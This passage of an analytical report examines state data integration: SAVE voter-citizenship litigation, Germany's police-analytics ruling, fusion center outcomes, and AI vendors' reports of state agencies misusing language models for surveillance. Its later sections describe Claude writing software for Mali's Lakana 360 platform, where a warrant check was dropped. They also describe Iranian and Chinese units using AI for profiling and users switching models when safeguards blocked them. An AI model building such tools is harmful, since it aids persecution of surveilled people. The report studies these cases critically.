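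SAVE does not remove anyone from the rolls. The government emphasises that a SAVE result never identifies a person as a noncitizen, only as someone whose citizenship could not be confirmed, and that the states decide what to do next. Under DHS's standard agreement, states are supposed to ask flagged voters for proof, but some cancelled the registrations of citizens, including members of the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voter participation. Sania and colleagues' warning about fragmented systems applies here because SSA supplies an old code, DHS passes on a result and a county cancels a registration, and each can blame the others.

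### The arguments in court

The League and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued in September 2025. Their request for an emergency order failed in November because they had not yet shown irreparable harm. The district court ruled in their favour on 22 June 2026, after the expanded system had been running for 13 months. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the system violated the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act, and set it aside nationwide.

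The central disagreement is about purpose. Sooknanan held that SSA had collected the data to check people's permission to work and eligibility for benefits, so checking voters was not a compatible use. The Department of Justice replied that Social Security numbers exist to identify people, which is how SAVE uses them. Banks, tax offices and licensing agencies also use them this way. Gregory Katsas, an appeals court judge who sided with the government, agreed that Sooknanan had defined the purpose too narrowly.

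The government's argument is stronger for the Social Security number than for the rest of the record. SAVE uses the number to find the right person, but it also reads their citizenship code, which SSA did not collect as an all-purpose identifier. If identifying people counts as the purpose of a common number, almost any linkage that uses the number is compatible with that purpose, and purpose limitation would protect people least where records are easiest to join.

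Another dispute concerns a 1996 immigration law that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship. The law also bars anyone, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law, from restricting the exchange of such information with the immigration authorities. The government reads this as overriding the privacy laws. Sooknanan and the majority of the appeals panel disagreed. If the government is right, a clause in an immigration law has let officials combine these records for decades, though they had not used it to do so.

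The government published its notices about the new SAVE in October and November 2025, more than five months after the launch. Katsas argued that these notices made the earlier violation irrelevant to whether the system could keep running. On this view, an agency can launch a system before publishing notice and face no consequences for the delay unless someone can prove damages.

The government also argued that sharing data within the government does not injure anyone in a way that courts can recognise. If courts accepted this argument, citizens could challenge what officials did with combined records, such as cancelling a registration, but often could not challenge the combining itself. Someone whose records an official secretly looked up would be especially unlikely to have their case heard.

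The government's case has some practical force. Federal law requires states to keep accurate voter rolls, and the old version of SAVE could not check a voter without a DHS number, which people born in the country generally do not have. Five states had sued before the expansion because the old system could not answer most of their requests. The government also argued that returning to the old system would make benefit fraud easier, and complained about the cost of maintaining two versions. According to AP's *Why a judge blocked use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026), DHS general counsel James Percival accused the left of denying that problems exist while fighting to stop the department from solving them.

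### From the June ruling to the Supreme Court

DHS disabled the expanded SAVE after the ruling but soon restored some features for Florida, Iowa, Indiana and Ohio. It had settled a lawsuit by those states in November 2025 by promising to keep searches by Social Security number and bulk uploads. On 7 July 2026 a Florida judge ordered DHS to honour the settlement, even though the other court's ruling still forbade the integration of records. DHS continued to withhold the restored features from all other states.

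The appeals court in Washington refused on 4 September to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. Three weeks later the U.S. Supreme Court suspended it until the appeals are over, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority said that the ruling kept the government from using "the program it believes is best suited to the task", according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court revives expansion of federal voter database* (2026). Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by the court's two other liberal justices, replied that the government suffers no harm when a court stops it from doing something it probably has no authority to do. She added that even a few disenfranchised voters would matter more.

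The order is temporary, and in late November the Supreme Court's docket showed no further ruling. In August the Court had also suspended a lower court's order against a related plan for DHS to compile a "State Citizenship List" for each state and send it to that state. A national list of eligible voters would go further than SAVE, because DHS would no longer have to wait for a state to ask.

The block did not fully separate the records even while it was in force. The administration told the courts that DHS officials had continued to use SSA data "in certain cases" to investigate possible illegal voting. In August DHS also began its own search for non-citizens on state voter rolls. PBS News reported that a federal whistleblower called the effort rushed and full of errors, while DHS said it was working diligently and professionally.

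### Germany's ruling on police analysis

US privacy law mainly regulates the transfer of records between agencies. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has gone further by treating the analysis of data as a separate intrusion. On 16 February 2023, it ruled against laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police automatically analyse the data they held. Hesse's police were already doing this with hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir's software.

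The court reasoned that combining files can reveal things about a person that no single file contains, so police need a specific justification for the analysis even if they obtained each file legally. How strong this justification must be depends on how much data the police use, whose data it is and what the software can do with it. The court noted that self-learning AI systems could make the intrusion more serious. Lawmakers may allow far-reaching analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as people's lives, against a sufficiently concrete danger. For less urgent purposes, they must limit the data or the methods.

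The ruling did not ban such platforms. The court gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to write a new law. The state did so and kept hessenDATA. Bavaria authorised its police to use Palantir's software in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg passed a similar law in November 2025. The Society for Civil Rights, which had coordinated the original complaints, challenged Bavaria's law before the same court in 2025.

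The German ruling has a clear advantage over the Privacy Act as AI improves, because it allows for better software to itself require stricter rules. Under the Privacy Act, a disclosure that was lawful in 2010 remains just as lawful when the receiving agency gets software that can infer far more from the record. The weakness of the German approach is that judges must know what the software can do, and a police force may add functions faster than cases can reach court.

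### A barrier or a delay

US laws delayed integration, but mostly after it had started. Courts restricted DOGE's access to Social Security records for about eleven weeks and restricted SAVE for about three months, with exceptions for four states. The Privacy Act is weak partly because an agency can start sharing records immediately, while opponents have to wait until they can prove harm. The Act also lets agencies write many of their own exceptions.

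Tax law has protected records better so far, probably because Congress specified the exceptions and attached prison terms to violations. This gives an IRS employee a personal reason to refuse a request for a file, whereas an SSA employee can often cite a published notice to justify releasing one. Even so, ICE obtained 47,000 addresses from the IRS before a judge intervened.

A delay can still matter if the government has a deadline. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, though they can still investigate individual voters. For the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, this period began on 5 August. The expanded SAVE was unavailable to most states from late June until 25 September, so they lost the use of it for the last six weeks in which mass removals would clearly have been legal. Appeals courts disagree about whether the 90-day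 rule protects people who were never eligible to vote, and the Supreme Court is due to decide. The Supreme Court majority cited the rule as a reason reviving SAVE would have limited effects. The rule limited what officials could do with the data, and in that election it may have protected voters about as much as the limits on sharing the data did.

None of this required better AI. SAVE compares numbers, names and dates of birth, which computers could do long before language models existed, and tax offices have matched addresses for decades. ELITE may use AI to rank addresses, but it still needs agencies to provide them. At least for finding known people and checking their status, the United States government was limited by permission rather than technology, and the administration loosened that limit by giving orders, replacing officials and winning appeals.

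When SAVE cannot settle a case automatically, DHS analysts now search other systems, and sometimes paper files, for proof that a flagged voter has naturalised. A model that could do this reliably would spare many citizens a demand for documents, but it would also remove one of the few points at which a person looks at the file before a state acts on it.

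## What US fusion centers produced from shared data

In late 2026 the Trump administration's consolidation of federal records was less than two years old, too recent to judge what officials had gained from it. Fusion centers have been sharing records for much longer, since about 2003. They are offices, usually owned by a state or a large city, where police and other officials pool information on possible threats, analyse it and pass it on. About 80 operate across the United States.

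### What the centers can search

The CIA had known since early 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 2001 hijackers, held a US visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until weeks before the attacks. Many officials concluded that the government had the right information but had not got it to the people who needed it. Fusion centers were meant to fix this, on the theory that access to data was the main limit on finding terrorists. The *NSI Status Report* (2010) quotes Gerald Bailey, who ran Florida's state police agency, as saying that police are good at gathering information, but "in order for that information to be useful, it must be shared".

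Fusion centers bring together federal, state and local police, first responders and people from selected companies, according to *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022) by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute. DHS provides money, staff and access to federal intelligence.

The databases vary by state. Analysts can generally search police files, criminal histories and driving licences, and some can search much more. Robert O'Harrow reported in the *Washington Post* in 2008 that Pennsylvania bought credit reports and ran facial recognition on licence photos, while analysts in Rhode Island could look up car rentals. Maryland used a data broker that claimed to have 12 billion records covering 98% of Americans.

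The centers also handle suspicious activity reports, which describe behaviour that might be related to terrorism. Suppose a guard at an oil refinery sees a man filming the gates and calls the police. An officer writes a report and a supervisor reviews it. In major cities, a counterterrorism expert reads it too, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *SAR Process Implementation Checklist*. A fusion center analyst then compares the report with a national list of suspicious behaviours and decides, partly by "personal judgment", whether the filming may be connected with terrorism.

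If the analyst thinks it may be, the center uploads the report to one or both of two national systems, which GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013) describes. Shared Spaces is a hub connecting the centers' own servers, while the FBI's eGuardian is more like a central database.

The FBI then assesses the report. According to GAO (2026), an assessment requires an authorised purpose but no particular evidence, and uses fairly unintrusive methods such as searching public records. To open an investigation, agents need an allegation or facts that point to a possible crime or security threat.

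By February 2013, 74 of the 78 fusion centers could share reports this way, on behalf of more than 14,200 local police agencies.

### The Senate investigation

In October 2012, after a two-year inquiry, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. The investigators read the 610 intelligence reports that DHS officers at the centers had drafted from April 2009 through April 2010. DHS cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated rules protecting Americans' privacy.

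Of the 386 unclassified reports that DHS published, only 94 had any connection with terrorism. Most of the others concerned ordinary crime, such as drug smuggling. DHS published most of the terrorism-related reports months late. More than a quarter of them seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process, and one repeated information from a months-old Justice Department press release.

One cancelled draft described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club told its members to be polite to police officers and obey the law. A DHS reviewer pointed out that the leaflet contained nothing illegal.

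In another failure, the state fusion center in Illinois reported in November 2011 that hackers in Russia had broken into a local water utility's control system and destroyed a pump. The login from Russia was real, but it came from a contractor who had checked the system while on holiday there, months before the pump failed. The center had the relevant data, and a phone call to the contractor would have cleared up the mistake.

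The subcommittee concluded that no center had made a "clear and unique intelligence contribution" that helped catch a terrorist or stop a plot, The Washington Times (2012) reported. DHS had credited the centers with helping uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012). But the FBI was already investigating the plotter, Najibullah Zazi, when Colorado's center began to help.

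DHS could only estimate that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion on fusion centers since 2003. The money reached the centers through broader grants to the states, and DHS did not track it closely. Some of it paid for flat-screen televisions and sport utility vehicles.

### The defence of the centers

DHS called the report out of date and misleading, and said the subcommittee had refused to look at relevant intelligence. Senator Tom Coburn, who led the investigation, accused the department of obstructing it.

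Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full committee, raised a better objection. According to Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012), he complained that the investigators had not reviewed the finished intelligence reports that Washington prepared from the centers' raw information. The centers existed because information that looks worthless by itself may matter once an analyst combines it with other information, but that does not excuse a report copied from a press release.

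Police associations replied that the subcommittee had judged the centers by the wrong standard, since the centers also worked on ordinary crime. Thomas O'Reilly, who had run the national reporting programme, compared them to an interstate highway that local people use for short trips. That may be fair, but the centers could be useful to a detective in New Jersey and still fail at the task Congress had funded them to do.

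O'Reilly also said the centers had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports in the past year. GAO's figures suggest that 25,000 was roughly the total in the system, and that this total had grown by about 8,100 in the year to October 2012.

A later review by the House Homeland Security Committee was more positive. Its staff visited ten centers, surveyed all 78, received answers from 68, and found that the network had matured a good deal. But the centers that answered had an interest in a favorable review.

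### Counting reports and investigations

By a rough estimate from GAO's audit, few suspicious activity reports led to FBI investigations, although the rate was rising. In fiscal year 2011 the systems gained about 12,700 reports and the FBI opened 475 investigations based on such reports, or one for every 27 new reports. The following year it opened 517, or about one for every 16.

By November 2013 the reports had aided 2,000 investigations, but there was no published count of arrests, according to Nextgov's *See Something Say Something Has Aided 2,000 Probes, But How Many Arrests?* (2013). The FBI could not say how many reports had led to an arrest because it tracked investigations in a separate system that did not link them to the reports.

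DHS rated 69% of a sample of 3,044 reports as useful or potentially useful. A report could earn this rating by meeting the national criteria and identifying a person or place, or by describing the incident in detail. The rating therefore shows that most of the sampled reports were complete enough to analyse, but not whether they helped anyone.

Some of what the centers produced did help. In July 2011 two Marines in Seattle reported that a driver had looked at the government plates on their vehicle and then tried to run them off the road. The FBI already had a file showing that the driver had recently been in touch with a man charged with plotting to attack a military site. Police arrested the driver that September. The centers' founders had hoped for results like this, and the report was useful because the FBI already had a reason to be interested in the driver.

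### Later studies and the 2020 leak

The Brennan Center's first major study of the network, in 2013, covered 19 fusion centers and 16 large police departments. According to Common Dreams (2013), it found "organized chaos", with information collected to varying local standards and too little quality control. Sharing that information also spreads the errors in it.

In June 2020 the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published BlueLeaks, 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police organisations, many of them fusion centers. Micah Lee, who went through the files for *The Intercept*, found a suspicious activity report about a student in Oregon who had written to California lawyers asking whether they would represent Black Lives Matter protesters for free. One lawyer thought the student was an "antifa terrorist" and forwarded the letter to the authorities, and an investigator in a district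 attorney's office passed it to the fusion center in Northern California.

According to Truthout's *The War on Terror Has Not Waned*, New Jersey analysts suspected that someone had altered a bus to use it as a bomb, but the driver had altered it to avoid fuel tax. A fusion center in Austin, Texas, monitored social media posts about the 2020 protests.

Leaks and campaigners' reports are bound to over-represent embarrassing cases. Official assessments have the opposite bias and mostly count output. The *2019 Fusion Centers Assessment Summary of Findings* lists 2,119 analytic products, 17% more than the year before, and 2,728 alerts and similar updates. It lists only 42 products that supported a specific case or operation, about one for every two centers in a year. The count must miss some help to investigators, since an analyst who answers a detective's question by phone produces no document.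 The assessment also reports that 86% of key customers found the centers' products timely. That would be a clear improvement if the Senate's complaint about late reports had applied across the network.

### Linked police data in Los Angeles

The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied what happens when police can search linked data in their daily work. For *Big Data Surveillance* (2017), Brayne spent two and a half years observing and interviewing 75 people, mostly in and around the Los Angeles Police Department. The department and the regional fusion center both used Palantir's software, which combined arrest records, licence-plate readings, notes on street stops and other files.

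The software was a powerful tool for finding people. A Palantir engineer showed Brayne how to turn a vague description of a man and his car into a short list of names. Officers could also ask for an alert whenever a wanted person or vehicle appeared in the data. People who had never had contact with the police could come up in these searches because they had lent someone a car or shared an address.

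The department's attempts to predict who would commit violence were less successful. One programme gave people five points each for a violent criminal record, a gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun and being on parole or probation, plus one point for every police contact. Officers looked for the people with the most points, so a high score led to more stops. Each stop counted as a contact and raised the score again.

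In 2019 the department's inspector general found that nearly half of the people it had labelled "chronic offenders" had been arrested for a violent crime at most once. The department ended the programme that year. The scores partly measured where officers had chosen to look, so better matching would not have helped.

Brayne set out to describe police work, not to measure crime, so the fieldwork cannot show whether joined data helped police catch more criminals. Brayne found that officers resisted the same technology when it tracked them. The department had fitted patrol cars with locators, but left them switched off for years in the area Brayne studied because the police union objected. Like the Chinese officials who withheld their files, the officers had good reason to fear how their superiors could use the data.

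### Was analysis the limit?

The centers widened access to records, but much of what they produced was poor. The simplest explanation is that they were limited by weak analysis and poor data. DHS gave its intelligence officers only about a week of training before sending them to the centers. Patrol officers, who supplied many of the observations, were trained with a 15-minute video, which only about 290,000 of 800,000 officers had seen by early 2013. Searching shared data can't recover details that an officer never recorded, such as the plate number of a van seen at a refinery.

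Another possible explanation is that terrorists are rare. Suppose ten of a year's 8,000 vetted reports concerned a real plot, and analysts recognised nine of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. They would flag about 400 innocent cases along with the nine real ones, so about 2% of their warnings would be right. Even good analysts with good data would therefore have stopped few plots. Rarity probably explains most of the Senate's finding that the centers had not stopped any, but it does not explain the late reports, the duplicates or the pump.

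Incentives may partly explain the poor quality of fusion center reports. DHS did not evaluate its officers on the quality of their reports, and submitting another report is easier than investigating whether the first one was right. Analysts also rarely learned what became of their work. All seven centers that GAO interviewed wanted to know the outcomes of the reports they submitted, but executives and analysts at four of them did not know that the FBI already provided some feedback through eGuardian.

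Legal limits, including the Privacy Act, had some effect too. The subcommittee counted 40 drafts that DHS cancelled after reviewers raised privacy or civil liberties concerns, about a fifth of all cancellations. Two centers stayed out of the reporting systems because of state law, and many others did not automatically send all their reports to the FBI. One center gave the FBI about 270 reports over 16 months, and about 10% of them met the national criteria for wider sharing.

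The FBI worried that it was missing important information as a result. It could have been, but the available examples give little sign that the withheld reports were better than the shared ones. None of the seven FBI-led task forces that GAO interviewed complained of getting too many irrelevant reports, which suggests that vetting filtered out at least some of them.

Fusion centers are an imperfect test of data integration because they mostly combined police files and reports of suspicious activity, and left out most tax, health and welfare records. A government that added those records might be better at predicting who is dangerous, but its analysts would also have many more innocent coincidences to rule out.

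### AI in the centers

Some centers had facial recognition, a form of AI, before 2010. It is hard to tell whether newer models have changed what the centers produce, because there seem to be no public figures comparing the quality of reports before and after the newer models arrived. Even basic research on the reports is scarce. Gruenewald, Turner and Hughes (2026) had to rely on non-public data from just two centers for *Suspicious Activity Reports (SARs) Intake, Triage, and Outcomes*. A July memo by NACCHO (2026), an association of local health officials, describes a mission that now includes public health emergencies and environmental hazards as well as terrorism, with DHS intelligence officers working alongside the centers' analysts.

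A current language model could probably have prevented some of the failures that the Senate found. It could check a draft against FBI reports and old press releases in seconds, or notice that the "Russian hacker" had used a contractor's login. In this respect, fusion centers support the view that once records are joined, model capability can limit what a state learns from them. But a careful analyst could have made the same checks in 2011, so a center that rewards volume might just use the model to write more reports. The lack of recorded outcomes would also make it hard to train or test a model to recognise the reports that matter.

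Looking up a known person is easier, and the centers seem to be good at it. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, found that the centers let ICE use local police databases and facial recognition that it otherwise could not have used for deportations. In March 2018 an ICE employee who could search only commercial databases emailed someone with more access to ask them to run a license plate, and received a plate-reader report.

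## Language models that build and run surveillance systems

Connecting police databases through fusion centers took years of work and federal grants. If one person with a capable AI model can now do comparable work, separate databases are only a temporary obstacle to surveillance, and data is not the main constraint on it, or soon won't be. Steiner and Bizer's experiment suggests this may be possible, but it did not use a government's files.

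Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the best evidence from real security services. It describes people who misused Claude, the company's family of AI models. Its surveillance cases date from January to July 2026 and involve state agencies, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors.

Anthropic can see what users asked Claude and how it answered, but much less of what happened afterwards. It picked the most notable cases, which it warns are not typical. News coverage adds little independent evidence. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) rely on the company's findings and on comments by Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence.

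Anthropic also benefits if the public takes the danger of AI surveillance seriously. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, describes the company's dispute with the US Department of Defense over using its AI to compile information on people in the United States. The government labelled Anthropic a national security threat, and the company sued. According to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026), civil liberties groups backed it partly because of its advocacy on AI surveillance. But Anthropic admits that its safeguards let through many requests they should have stopped, which a company trying only to look good would probably have left out.

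### Lakana 360

The case most directly relevant to data integration comes from Mali, a West African country under military rule. A single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, worked with the state intelligence service, ANSE. The subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks.

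The platform collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can recognise a speaker who switches SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and infer secret meetings. It also matches people against the national biometric civil registry and other state registries, so it integrates state data as well as intercepting communications.

An intelligence officer can enter any phone number into the platform and get a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records, but the consultant designed the platform to get around this requirement. The platform can keep data indefinitely, and the warrant check was removed from the part that writes dossiers, according to Anthropic "at the operator's request". "Operator" could mean a phone company, but Anthropic mostly uses the word for the people who run a surveillance operation,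 so the request probably came from the consultant or the intelligence service.

Anthropic's account is also inconsistent about which model wrote the dossiers. One passage describes the consultant directing Claude to generate them, while others describe Claude only as designing the software. The second version fits the finished platform better, because the platform runs entirely on local machines with other language models.

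For the same reason, banning the consultant's account stopped Claude's work on the design but did not affect the platform. Klein told Axios that other users had also moved to open-source models, which anyone can download and run, when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way.

It is unclear how much the platform has achieved. Anthropic writes that the platform monitors the 25 million SIM cards, whereas *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP published in Al-Monitor, calls it "capable of monitoring" them. Neither source gives the number of dossiers or arrests. Anthropic cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch on Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists, but does not connect any of these cases to Lakana 360.

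### What Mali already had

Claude supplied the labour of software engineers. Most of the other things the platform needed were already in place:

| What the platform needed | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Biometric records under one number | A state programme begun in 2009 |
| Power over the phone companies | Telecommunications and cybercrime laws |
| Software design and code | Claude, directed by one consultant |
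| Dossiers | Language models, run locally after deployment |
| People to question or detain targets | The existing security services |

The registry began as an attempt to repair Mali's weak civil registration. According to a presentation published by ID4Africa, an organisation that promotes identity systems, the government wanted one database containing everyone's civil status and location, biometrics for people aged 15 and over, and a unique number for each person. *Identite juridique* (2025), by the Direction Nationale de l'Etat Civil, reports that the state had issued more than 20 million numbers by 2025. Officials also use the registry to help compile the electoral roll.

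It has large gaps, however. Mali registers only about 20% of deaths, so many of the numbers presumably belong to people who have died.

The state's power over phone companies also predates language models. Toussi, writing for the African internet policy group CIPESA, explains that the telecommunications law lets the government requisition every network for a limited period when public security requires it. A 2019 cybercrime law requires providers to have the technical means to intercept communications. A 2013 law lets personal data be kept only for a specified period and purpose, which is hard to reconcile with a platform that can keep data indefinitely.

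Mali could in principle have bought a similar system years earlier. From 2017, a Dubai-based company supplied Mauritius with a system for intercepting calls, internet traffic and messages, according to the newsletter CybAfrique. The main obstacle for a poorer government may have been the price. *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #8* (2026), from the Human Rights Foundation, cites research showing that 11 African countries have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems, an average of over $180 million each. Much of that money must have gone on cameras and other equipment that a language model cannot replace, but a consultant with a Claude subscription still costs very little by comparison.

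Mali comes close to the test in which models improve while access to data stays the same. The registry and the legal powers had existed for years, and a platform that joined the records appeared soon after models became good enough to build it. In the toy model, P (the share of records that agencies let one another use) was already high for the intelligence service, T (the share that the technology could join) was low, and Claude raised T. Joined data may well have been the binding constraint in Mali, but it was scarce for lack of engineering, which a better model could supply.

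The military takeover in 2020 could also explain the timing, since the new rulers may have wanted a system that earlier governments never ordered. Without knowing when the intelligence service first asked for one, it is hard to say how much of the change came from the model.

Claude also could not supply the identities of phone users. In June 2026, Mali's telecommunications regulator invited bids to equip a platform for identifying phone subscribers (AMRTP, *Avis d'Appel d'Offres Ouvert*, 2026). The notice does not mention Lakana 360, but it suggests that the state could not yet reliably tell who held each SIM card. A dossier on a phone number is much less useful without the user's name. Voice recognition can show that two SIM cards have the same user, but it can name that user only if the state already has a named recording to compare.

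### Arman, Iran's shared case file

In Iran, the shared database existed before the language model was used. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units that it links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. Both units entered what they collected into Arman, a system in which provincial units add to a central case file. A person's file contains their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, as well as a tab labelled "action".

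One of the units has seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces. It gave Claude Arman's existing code and had it build a web interface. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do the work of an engineering department. Claude wrote software that linked phone numbers and messaging accounts to real identities, and a browser extension that secretly collected the identities of social media users. The two units shared no code or staff, but both asked Claude to fix the same problems they had using Arman.

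Bad software can therefore keep officials from fully using a central database meant for them. Claude probably made the records these units already had much easier to use, but it did not get them any records that another agency had refused them. Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a platform that combines licence-plate readings with identifiers from mobile phones. This is closer to integration in the strict sense, since it joins two kinds of records that the police could otherwise search only separately.

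The first unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. That is about 17 a day, or one in every 14,000 people in a country of roughly 90 million. Anthropic does not say how many of these profiles involved Claude. Even with a shared case file, the unit was not monitoring the whole population, perhaps because it lacked staff or was interested only in certain people.

The same unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. An analyst who spent five seconds on each tweet could have read them all in about 27 working days. The model therefore saved the unit perhaps a month of one person's time, a useful but modest gain.

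The units also vetted candidates for official posts. This is control within the state, and it needs little enforcement capacity.

### Chinese analysts and police

According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts, but now a single office uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. If an analyst could finish one investigation each working day, 3,000 a month would take about 150 analysts.

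Anthropic makes this claim only in its summary of trends. The detailed case describes one person running four streams of work, which seems consistent with the claim. But it gives no figures for the earlier staff or their output, so readers cannot calculate how much more productive the unit became.

The unit compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier followed a template with sections for the person's activities related to China, their scandals and possible leverage over them. A model that has to fill in a section on leverage may well produce something even when there is little to find. An office that counts reports can easily end up with useless ones, as fusion centers did. Anthropic gives no evidence on how many of these dossiers were accurate or led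 to any action.

A municipal cyber police unit came closer to joining government records when it used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to monitor online opinion, query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. The police could presumably search that database already, so Claude saved them work without giving them new access. A model working for the police in City Z would not have given the census office the records it lacked.

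In a linked case, a police academy student used a single prompt to have Claude pick out ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the authorities, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements closely. Officers would still have to carry out any of these measures.

Some of the work was small in scale. A contractor who probably served Chinese government clients used Claude to turn foreign news into official briefings, scored by political sensitivity, processing 15 to 30 or more articles a day. One person could read that many in a morning, so Claude saved labor more by translating and formatting than by reading more than people could.

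Language was also the main benefit Claude provided in an operation against Uyghurs in Syria. Over several days, Claude helped a user who spoke no Arabic recruit informants in the Syrian dialect. Anthropic believes, with low confidence, that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security. The model took over part of the fifth step in the surveillance chain, acting on a person, because the action consisted of conversation. But the user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in western China, and only China's domestic security forces could use those relatives to threaten them.

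OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted to compare transport bookings with police records to get early warning of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. This is the kind of data integration this report covers, but the user asked only for help writing a proposal, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built the system. It called its cases a "limited snapshot" that pointed to individual users rather than large-scale adoption by institutions.

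A year later, Anthropic found a state security bureau that had produced its own manual on using AI. Adoption probably grew in that time, although the two companies may also have caught different kinds of users.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Chinese operation, which used hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese AI models to harass and discredit critics of the Communist Party. This shows that a security service can adopt language models and still keep a large staff. It does not contradict Anthropic's claim about the religious affairs unit, because spreading propaganda and harassing people are different work from compiling dossiers.

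### Cheaper software and cheaper reading

In Mali and in much of the Iranian work, language models made software easier to write, while in the Chinese cases they mostly reduced the labor of reading.

Software is largely a one-off expense. Code that connects a phone network to a civil registry keeps working without the model that wrote it. But a model has to read each new file, at some expense each time, so an agency needs one for as long as it wants new dossiers. If a company bans an agency's account, the agency keeps any software the model wrote but can't have new files read until it installs another model. Lakana 360 depends on both model-written code and model reading, but it had already replaced Claude with local models for the reading.

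The mechanisms also ease different constraints. Cheaper software raises T, so it helps an intelligence service that is allowed to use most of the state's records but can technically join only some of them. Cheaper reading would not help that service until it had joined the records. A service that has joined its records but has too few analysts to read them, as may have been the case for the Chinese police unit, gains control from cheaper reading but not from better software for joining records.

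Neither mechanism helps an agency that another agency has refused.

The speed at which language models read records could matter far more in future than it did in most of these cases. If an analyst needed a day to write a dossier, writing one for each of Mali's 25 million SIM cards would take about 114,000 analysts a year. A hundred copies of a model, each taking one minute per dossier, could finish in less than six months. Officers would still have to read the results, which at five minutes per dossier would take about 1,200 of them a year.

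Lakana 360 avoids this problem by writing dossiers only when an officer asks for one. A government that wanted to watch everyone would have to let a model decide which dossiers deserve attention. In some of Anthropic's cases, models already suggest targets, though they do so from social media posts rather than the records of a whole population.

### Older models and familiar targets

All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and none involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's newer and most capable models. Axios concluded that governments did not need the most powerful models to expand their surveillance significantly. The record-matching results, in which small models did about as well as large ones, are consistent with this.

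This is a problem for any plan to prevent such surveillance by restricting only the most advanced models. But model capability may still have mattered, since the models these users chose were far better at programming than anything available a few years earlier. Anthropic's newest models may also have been absent partly because they had stronger safeguards, or because the company failed to detect their misuse.

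Klein told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing who governments target. In nearly every case, the targets belonged to groups that these governments had long persecuted, such as Tibetans, Falun Gong followers, and Iranian minorities and exiles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise found that malicious users, including hackers and scammers, tended to add AI to their existing methods rather than build new ones around it.

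Klein is probably right about which groups governments care about, but a government with the same enemies can monitor many more of them. The religious affairs unit's targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, including a college instructor at an institution affiliated with Falun Gong. A government might not have used a week of an analyst's time on such a person, but it could easily use a few minutes of a model's. Anthropic has no figures from before the units adopted AI, so it can't show whether they now target less prominent people than they used to. Lakana 360 is the clearest exception to Klein's claim, because it collects data on nearly everyone with a phone.

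### Engineers who might refuse

A model can also weaken legal limits indirectly, by reducing how many people must cooperate. When DOGE wanted access to federal systems in 2025, 21 technologists resigned rather than help. In Mali, one consultant did the work of an engineering team, so hardly anyone could object when the warrant check disappeared. Better models may therefore raise P after all, if the people who would have insisted on a court order are no longer needed.

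A model can itself refuse requests, and Claude declined some of the worst ones in these cases, such as help with covert interrogation in the Syrian operation and explicit profiling in Iran. It refused much less reliably when the request looked like ordinary programming, and in Iran it helped build many of the surveillance tools. A connection between two databases looks much the same whether it serves a pension office or a secret police force, so a model often has less information about what its work is for than an employee who knows where they work.

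Refusals also have little effect when the user can turn to another model. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

The people who hold the data are harder to replace. Lakana 360 needed connections to three mobile networks and a civil registry, and Anthropic does not explain how the consultant got them. If the phone companies or the registry's staff had been able to refuse, the platform would have had no data to search, even if Claude had written the same software.

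## Bought, intercepted and public data as substitutes for state records

When a tax office refuses to give another agency someone's address, that agency may be able to buy it from a data broker. Data brokers collect records on nearly everyone and also sell them to advertisers, insurers and employers. A state can also intercept communications, as Mali does, or collect what people post in public. If these sources can replace administrative data, keeping agencies' records separate protects people much less than it seems to.

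### From an app to a government buyer

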